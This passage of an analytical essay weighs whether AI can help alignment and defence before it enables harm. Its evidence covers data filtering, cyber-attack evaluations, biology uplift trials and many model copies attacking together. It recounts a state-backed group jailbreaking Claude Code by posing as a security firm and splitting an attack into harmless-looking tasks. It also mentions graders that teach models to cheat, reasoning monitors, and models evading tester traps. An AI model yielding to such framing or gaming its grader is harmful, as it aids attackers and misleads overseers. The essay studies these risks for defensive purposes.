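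Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its released models and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well models predict text, which may not reflect what they can do in practice. The company also acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier proof of concept for the same idea, removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology material from small models. *DETER* (2026) applies a kind of reverse training to the unwanted material during pretraining, to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

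If modules work at frontier scale, they would reduce the harm to legitimate work in related fields, because a vaccine researcher could have the complete model. They wouldn't help much with abilities that aren't tied to a subject, such as long-range planning. Nobody has shown how to confine that ability to a module, or how to delete it without also deleting the planning that experiments need.

### Limiting autonomy

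The Singapore Consensus also recommends limiting how much an AI agent can affect the world. A common way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains its mistakes. A sandbox can prevent a good deal of harm, but it doesn't change which abilities the agent has. To change those, a developer would have to avoid training the agent on long, independent tasks.

The aim would be an agent like the second version of Heron, with planning at 5, which can run alignment experiments but can't attack a defended network. The developer would have to stop improving planning at exactly the right level and keep it there while improving everything else. Customers would probably prefer a competitor's agent that can work alone for a month.

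A more promising option is a system with broad knowledge that only answers questions. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to break a safety rule, so that the action can be blocked. This would be valuable and would not require the system to plan far ahead. But the system would need a thorough understanding of how actions cause harm, so this approach would reduce autonomy without reducing dangerous knowledge.

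### Could a narrower system be useful enough?

Narrow systems easily meet the least demanding standard, speeding up human researchers, but they don't speed up a whole project much. By the formula for partial automation, a tool that instantly does a tenth of the work makes the project at most about 1.11 times as fast (1/0.9). A narrow system also needs a well-defined problem and plenty of examples with known answers, both of which protein structure prediction had. Alignment research has few such problems, and a researcher moves constantly between code, statistics, other people's papers and arguments about what a result means. A general model can help with all of these, which is a large part of why developers use general models for research. Developers can also sell general models to more customers.

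Removing particular subjects from a general model hinders alignment research much less than making the whole system narrow. The Anthropic agents that looked for ways to reduce faults in a model needed programming and machine learning, but had no obvious need for virology. An agent like that could probably do supervised alignment research while knowing very little about pathogens. For alignment research and virology, the experiments give real reason to think that developers can deliberately widen the window, provided that the agent can't look up the missing knowledge.

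Filtering does almost nothing to separate alignment research from AI R&D automation, because both depend on programming and machine learning. An alignment MVP could also be ignorant of virology, but it would still need expert judgement about how advanced AIs behave. Filtering's success with virology therefore doesn't weaken the argument that such judgement comes with dangerous abilities.

A pivotal act might in principle need only a narrow system. The molecular engineering that Yudkowsky preferred to alignment research suggests one candidate, a system that only designs molecular machines. But nobody has the data to train one, and its designs would be dangerous in anyone's hands, no matter how little the system itself could plan.

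Rathi and Radford suggest extending filtering to misalignment by leaving out text about the traps that testers set for AIs and about how people monitor a model's written reasoning. A model that didn't know about these safeguards might find them harder to evade. It would also be bad at alignment research, since designing and improving such safeguards is a large part of that work.

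## What if the useful task is itself the dangerous one?

Leaving virology out of an AI's training barely reduces its usefulness to an alignment researcher, who doesn't need it. But an AI that can find software flaws for a security engineer can probably also help someone break in. For tasks like this, the useful ability and the harmful ability are the same, so there is no window between them, and no choice of training data will create one.

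Even when the useful task is the dangerous one, the same ability can help without causing harm. The outcome depends on who has access to the system, what it is allowed to access or change, how fast people trying to help or harm can act on its output, and how many attempts each group can make. These conditions separate help from harm fairly well in some fields and badly in others.

### Finding a flaw in order to fix it

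A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of it. An engineer who wants to repair a vulnerability and a thief who wants to use it both have to find it first. Both often then build an exploit, the engineer because that is the surest way to show that a suspected vulnerability is real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake bank website that looked genuine. The exploit was also good evidence for the library's maintainers, who have since fixed the flaw.

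The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability from the attacker's side. One of its exercises, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step network attack on which Anterola and colleagues based their cyber threshold. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

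AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a later checkpoint (the same model after more training) finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

Ten runs per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 successes would still occur about 37% of the time, given 9 successes in 20 runs. The success on the second network is better evidence that the later checkpoint had improved.

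The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. They have no defenders or defensive software, and the model starts with network access and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its Astra model. It confirmed that level in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, about seven months after the first High deployment.

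Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate work led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser (one with strong added protections) and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI assessed its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the expert work. But the targets were real products, so the evidence is more worrying than results from a simulated network with nobody guarding it.

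During the new ExploitBench test, which measured how dangerous Astra was, the model also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, so the test produced useful bug reports.

### Choosing who gets the ability

Because the useful skill is also the dangerous one, developers have tried to limit who can use it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

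CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the three tiers that replaced Anthropic's access arrangements in October. The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and is closed to individuals. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests things like power grids and flight systems. Anthropic and the US government vet this group's members together.

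Everyone else gets a model that is supposed to refuse. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each rephrased request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would succeed about half the time. The number of attempts matters as much as the refusal rate, so it helps that OpenAI now looks for abuse across a user's conversations and refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky.

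Stricter refusals also hinder defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and Anthropic has said that making safeguards both strong and precise is a major challenge when a skill has helpful and destructive uses. A vetted engineer can apply for more access, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may never do so.

A head start also ends when other developers catch up. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 had already matched that model's first result on The Last Ones. Staged access gives defenders some months, and its value depends on how much they can fix in that time.

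### Whether defenders gained

Defenders clearly got better at finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported more than ten thousand serious ones in the first month, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. CNA reports that by October the partners had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some partners and doesn't include how many of the flaws they repaired.

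Repairs have been far slower for open-source software, which much of the internet depends on and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company gave reasonable explanations, including that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked it to slow down.

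The later numbers are worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 (about 0.6%) as fixed. Since 8 September, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is openly sceptical of the project. The ledger also probably understates the repairs. VulnCheck's analyst Patrick Garrity had noted two months earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202. But even two or three times as many fixes would leave nearly all the findings unrepaired. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that outsiders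 can't resolve such discrepancies because Anthropic won't release the details.

Some of the unrepaired findings don't need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service that leaves the checking to them. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Garrity also found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The real backlog is therefore smaller than the ledger's total, but maintainers have to sort through the findings to learn that.

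VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the count would also be low if the project were working well, because defenders would have fixed the vulnerabilities before anyone used them. Nobody has estimated how many break-ins there would have been without the project, so the low count is only weak evidence for either reading.

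Organisations that repair their own code have benefited more from AI than those that depend on volunteers. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the customers owning the code. Early access helped defenders who had engineers and the authority to change the code. For the rest, AI helped with finding vulnerabilities, which was already easier than fixing them.

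### The race after a fix

Publishing a repair starts a second contest, in which staged access helps little. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines changed, and work out what was wrong. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An n-day is easier to exploit because the attacker has much less code to search, so a weaker model is enough.

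In November, Google reported a system that does this without a person approving each attack. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that Google's researchers found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system compared popular website software before and after each security fix, wrote an attack, and launched it at sites still running the old version. The server also held data stolen from victims. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* notes that Google did not show that all of the system's exploits worked or that every stage of every break-in was automatic.

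The same article describes a better-documented campaign against PaperCut, software that manages printers. Four days after a security notice in August, an attacker began building exploits, and the first real victim followed in under four hours. Investigators counted 395 affected organisations in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 of them, and a filter in front of one website stopped at least one attempt. Twelve successes out of 395 may be a good result for an attacker, but each defender had to get its own repair right the first time.

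Because of this difference in attempts, a success rate of 3 in 10 in AISI's tests is more dangerous than it sounds. An attacker who tried ten networks as weak as The Last Ones would have a 97% chance of breaking into at least one.

Defenders are usually slower as well. The Zero Day Clock, a tracking website, estimates that the average time from the announcement of a flaw to its first known use in an attack fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* reports this estimate and also describes a September attack on a Dutch institute that itself reports vulnerabilities. Staff detected the intruding AI agents after 19 minutes but took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the attack. The organisation caused the delay, so a more capable defensive model would not have removed it unless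 someone had let the model act by itself.

Defenders have an advantage over attackers because only they have the right to change the system. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Claude searched 25 projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. One was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Its maintainers responded with a version in which about 20% of the code can no longer be reached before a user has logged in. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code without showing attackers where they are.

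The same right also allows blocking an attack before the repair is ready. In November OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free Linux tool that uses AI-written shields to stop exploits while the service keeps running (The Hacker News, *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits*, 2026). It is too new for anyone to know how well it works. If tools like these spread, defenders may have the advantage in the long run, since software has a finite number of flaws and its owners can close off whole areas at once. So far in 2026, though, AI has sped up finding flaws a great deal, writing attacks considerably, and installing repairs much less.

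### Designing molecules

A drug designer needs to know which molecules are poisonous to avoid them. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues showed that software built to avoid poisons can easily be made to look for them. Their company's software proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the misuse of science, they turned the penalty into a reward. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be more toxic, though the team made none of them.

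The useful and harmful systems differed here by only one setting, so the thresholds for useful and dangerous capability were as close together as in computer security. But a list of predicted poisons is far from a weapon. Some of the predictions would be wrong, and some of the molecules would be very hard to make. Anyone who tried to make them would need chemicals, equipment and skill, and would risk poisoning themselves.

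In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Hie and colleagues went beyond prediction and used versions of the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame the resistance of some *E. coli* strains to the natural virus, which is promising for treating infections that antibiotics can't. Using the same ability to design a virus that gets past a person's defences would be catastrophic, but the ability may not transfer easily because the Evo models learned from data without human viruses.

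About one design in 20 worked, so the team needed many attempts. They could test the designs openly in an ordinary laboratory because the viruses were harmless to people. Someone developing a human pathogen would have to test each design in secret and at much greater risk. That limits how many attempts they can make, which is a real barrier, whereas in computer security a failed attempt uses only a few tokens.

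Restricting access is a weaker barrier for downloadable models, since their developers can't refuse a request or close an account. Control has to come later, for example when a customer orders DNA. Many suppliers compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and their partners reported in *Science* that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening software often missed them. Redesigning a protein so that it keeps working is a normal part of making better medicines and enzymes. The researchers told the software's makers before they told the public, and the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to still work.

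Biology differs from software once an attack has begun. A company can sometimes repair a program within hours and send the fix to every customer, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and people have to agree to take it. So defence in biology depends more on stopping the first attempt. How much AI helps a novice attempt an attack is a separate question from what design tools can do for experts, who currently gain the most from them.

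### Research on AI itself

Work on making AI safer has often made it more capable or easier to sell. In 2017 Christiano, then at OpenAI, led a paper on training systems with people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. He and his colleagues wanted to teach systems goals that nobody could write down. Developers later used the method to turn language models that only continued a text into chatbots that follow instructions. This made the models far more useful and brought in a great deal of money for building stronger ones.

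Astra is a more recent example. OpenAI credits its improved behaviour partly to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A grader that gives a model points for cheating teaches it to cheat. Correcting the grader makes the model more honest, and it also rewards the model for actually solving the problem, so it probably made Astra better at its work too.

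The argument that some safety work is separable from capability work is based on what the safety work produces. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop whatever looks unauthorised. These classifiers don't make Astra more capable, and they use computing power that could have gone elsewhere. The same seems true of isolating a model during tests, checking it for hidden aims, or deciding whether the evidence justifies a release. A developer who cared only about capability would have little reason to pay for most of this.

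That holds up fairly well for the direct effects, but less well for the indirect ones. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI held back its largest training run until stronger protections were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. The protections didn't increase what the model could learn, but the run went ahead because of them. They also didn't make training faster than if OpenAI had ignored the danger, so safety work like this speeds up development only if the developer would otherwise have waited.

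Tests for dangerous abilities are meant only to measure them, but they can leak into training. OpenAI feared this had happened with ExploitBench. A good public test of hacking is also good training material for anyone who wants a model to hack better.

Alignment research and work on a stronger successor draw on the same machine-learning skills. Giving an AI only safety assignments changes what it produces, but it could still do the other work if someone asked or it got the chance. The window between being able to do supervised alignment research and being able to contribute to a stronger successor is therefore very narrow, even if some of the finished work is useful only for safety.

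Restricting access helps a lot in computer security, where Anthropic can give Mythos to a bank's security team and withhold it from a thief. It does almost nothing to separate alignment research from building a stronger AI, because the people who would use an AI for these tasks work for the same company, often on the same team, and the company wants both done.

Limits on what the system can access are more promising. As Carlsmith pointed out, alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities research, so a developer could give the system enough for experiments on small models but not enough to train a successor. Outsiders could in principle check such a limit, since large training runs need large data centres. But some capabilities research also needs little computing power. A more efficient training method that the system discovers on a small model may work on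 a large one, and the limit would not stop the developer from trying it.

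## Do abilities that help attackers arrive before those that help researchers?

An ability that serves both attackers and researchers may still become useful to one group earlier, because the two groups need different things from an AI. A novice who wants to make a known weapon needs an explanation of what specialists already know, while a scientist who already knows it needs a new result. If explaining old methods takes a less capable AI than finding new ones, AI becomes dangerous in this way before it is much use for research, and for that harm there is no window in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous.

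### Reasons to expect misuse first

Language models learn from what people have written, so published methods are among the things they learn best. Researchers at the forefront of a field already know these methods, but novices don't.

Attackers can also put up with unreliable tools. A criminal whose AI agent breaks into one in 20 poorly defended networks will very probably get into at least one of 60. An alignment researcher who receives 60 proposed results, three of them correct, has to check all 60 to find the three. At two hours each, that takes 120 hours, and a wrong result that gets through may do more harm than no result. An attacker also doesn't have to convince an employer or a reviewer that the tool is trustworthy.

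But repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which attempt worked. A hacker usually finds out within seconds, whereas a would-be weapon maker may not find out for weeks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, on unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms, the model's average score was 0.45, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised it to 0.81. Anthropic considered the average more realistic, because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers to believe.

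### Reasons to expect research first

An AI can describe how to make a biological or chemical weapon, but a novice still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. Attackers also need to succeed only once, but this is less of an advantage when success requires getting every stage right.

AI research avoids most of these barriers because it happens largely in code. An AI agent can write an experiment, run it on the computers it already uses and read the score. Programming tasks often come with automatic tests, so developers can cheaply train models on them, and customers pay well for models that can program. These advantages apply only to research that people can check, so they give more reason to expect early help with experiments than with the judgement an alignment MVP would need.

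Legitimate researchers also have equipment, colleagues who catch mistakes and suppliers who will sell to them. Most of the time they can use a model without running into its refusals.

Which of these considerations matter most depends on the harm. Researchers have tested the question most directly in biology, by giving people an AI and measuring how much more they can do with it.

### Two precautionary classifications

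Anthropic released Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which make a model harder to steal and block certain kinds of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reason was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

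The control group scored 25% on average, people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%. That made the uplift 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had judged an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and 5 or more a significant additional risk.

Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, but the company thought the result too close to rule out the higher risk. The numbers support its caution, since the control group's and Opus 4 group's scores each had a margin of 13 points, and the uplift would have been 3.15 if the control group had scored 20% instead of 25%. But all the participants made critical mistakes, so a higher score didn't mean a workable plan. When Anthropic applied the protections, it said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them.

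OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Both classifications were precautions, like the later one for Opus 5.5, so their dates don't show when the models crossed the threshold.

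### What novices did in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether novices can turn such help into laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI.

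The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead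 at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to settle the main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the three central tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help at all.

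The estimate for a typical task is more informative, because it implies that a very large uplift is unlikely for these models and these users. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Why written tests look more alarming

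Written tests from the same period gave a very different impression. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

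One reason for the difference is that written tests score only whether an answer is correct, while laboratory results also depend on how well someone carries out the instructions. Cells die if someone contaminates them, even if the instructions were perfect. Hong and colleagues found that participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a procedure probably teaches some skills better than reading about it.

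Another reason is that novices don't use a model's full abilities. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a novice often doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown the model what had gone wrong. The models also often made mistakes when participants needed particular DNA sequences and materials. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their novices did worse with a model than the model did alone.

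This part of the difference may shrink as people get used to AI and the tools get easier to use. It may already be smaller for people with some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The main laboratory trial recruited novices, so it can't show how much people with that training gain.

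The laboratory trial also left out some of the real difficulty, because Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. Their 5% to 7% success rates therefore don't mean that one novice in 15 or 20 could make a virus at home.

The two kinds of evidence may conflict less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 for Opus 4 falls just inside the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62, although the two are on different scales, the first for the quality of a plan and the second for success at a task. Both are compatible with AI giving novices real help that still left nearly all of them unable to finish.

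### Trials with the models of 2026

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The AI company Reflection is in the early stages of running such trials for more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For now, the evidence on newer models comes from written plans.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

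The best protocol still had two fatal mistakes. Someone whose protocol improves from 6.6 fatal mistakes to 4.3 has made progress, but the protocol still doesn't work. Anthropic added that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because the laboratory work is hard for experts too. An earlier trial of Opus 4.5 had found an average of 5.6 mistakes under slightly different conditions. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse than the older model, so the difference suggests that trials with 10 or 12 people are noisy.

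Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial at Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts, most with at least one relevant college course, to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

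The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and repeat tests no longer found material uplift. Experts nevertheless judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, so good instruction evidently didn't guarantee a much better plan.

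Such a strict standard avoids false alarms but misses some real uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They warn against relying only on strict statistical corrections for multiple comparisons, which Gupta and colleagues used. They also say that most earlier trials by AI developers had too few participants or lacked proper controls.

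Reflection's own small trial instead compared two recent AI models. Novices planned how to reconstruct one virus with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a competitor's model, Kimi K3, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Because both groups used a recent model, even a reliable finding of no difference would not show how much either model helps a novice.

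Biologists doing legitimate work have also gained. In September 2026, Anthropic described an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with PhD-level training and someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to design a way for a crop to resist an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

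Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The company reported no comparison with teams working without AI, so this is only the participants' opinion. But it fits the other evidence that models are good at filling gaps in a trained person's knowledge. Anthropic's testers also found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes forward.

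### Espionage with a programming tool

In computer security, evidence also comes from real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying operation that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

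The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including scouting targets, writing exploits, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

By the formula for partial automation, if AI does 80% of the work almost instantly, the same staff can run about five times as many operations, and at 90%, ten times as many. But Anthropic's estimate is too rough for these figures to be precise. Security researchers complained that the company had published none of the technical traces others would need to recognise or check the attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators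 had to check its work.

Most of the tools in the operation were ordinary and freely available. The case therefore supports the argument that misuse can come early when the methods are known, there are many targets and an attacker quickly learns what has worked. It's weaker evidence about novices, because a state-sponsored group presumably already knew how to break into networks, and AI mainly let it do more with fewer people.

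### The order in each field

The answer depends on how much AI must help researchers to count as useful. Programmers had been using Claude Code for months before the spying operation, so AI had already met the lowest standard, speeding up human experts. It was much further from meeting higher standards. When Anthropic surveyed its own researchers about Opus 4 in May 2025, they reported some productivity gains, but all agreed that it couldn't do the work of an entry-level researcher. The table lists later developments side by side.

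| When | Help for attackers | Help for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Opus 4 helps novices make known weapons | Opus 4 makes Anthropic's staff somewhat more productive |
| September 2025 | A spying group hands Claude Code most of its work | Programmers already use the same tool for ordinary work |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview completes a simulated attack on a corporate network, but protocols written with it still contain fatal mistakes | Experts say Mythos Preview fits weeks of reading into one session, while Anthropic sees no dramatic speed-up of AI research |
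| August–September 2026 | OpenAI treats Astra as Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI announces ten mathematical results found by Astra |
| November 2026 | Google reports a system that turns software repairs into attacks | Anthropic declares its threshold for faster AI research met |

In computer security, attackers and defenders began to benefit at about the same time because they use the same skill. But a model could complete a simulated network attack alone before any model could replace an alignment researcher. It is therefore probably too late to get an alignment MVP before AI can do serious damage in cyberspace. The timing is much closer if AI only needs to do supervised research.

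As far as anyone can tell, AI has helped researchers before it has helped attackers make known biological weapons. It already saves trained scientists a lot of time, but nobody has shown that it can enable a novice to make a working pathogen. The evidence is thin because the only large laboratory trial used 2025 models. This may change if automated laboratories do the hands-on work, or if people with some training gain much more from AI than novices do.

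In mathematics, abilities that help researchers have arrived well before those that help attackers. Few attacks depend on a new theorem, although a proof that broke a widely used form of encryption would be an exception.

The abilities needed to design new kinds of biological weapon are harder to separate from those needed for new science. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for novel weapons because the model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts were likely to catch. An alignment MVP would also need to avoid these weaknesses. An AI that overcame them would probably get better at alignment research and weapons design at about the same time, though it would still need a laboratory for the weapons work.

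## Can many copies be dangerous together when each one is not?

An AI company that has trained one model can run thousands of copies of it at once, and so can anyone who steals it. A capability threshold for one copy may therefore not account for what many copies could do together. They can make more attempts at the same task in less time. If they can communicate, they can also divide up the work and share what they learn. The upper edge of the window then depends partly on how many copies are running and whether they can communicate, even if nobody improves the model.

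### A thousand attempts

If an instance of a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at an attack on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 95% in 3,000. A developer who tested the model ten times would see no successes 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰), and would probably conclude that it couldn't carry out the attack.

If each try takes a day, a single instance needs almost three years to make 1,000 tries, during which defenders can repair a lot, but 1,000 instances can make them all in one day.

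The 63% depends on the tries being independent, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things. Suppose the attack is hopeless against half of all targets, and each try has a 1-in-500 chance against the rest. The average chance per try is still one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries against a single target succeeds falls to about 43%. In the extreme case, the model always breaks into one target in 1,000 and never into the others, so 1,000 copies attacking the same target do no better than one. Criminals who don't care whom they rob can spread their copies over many targets, so they gain more from extra copies than someone attacking a particular victim.

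Some failures seem to be shared. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, despite many attempts. Some of these tasks are probably impossible, so extra copies would not help with them.

Alarms can reduce the danger much further. Suppose the 1,000 copies try one after another, and defenders stop all remaining tries as soon as they notice a failure.

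| Share of failures that defenders notice | Chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% |
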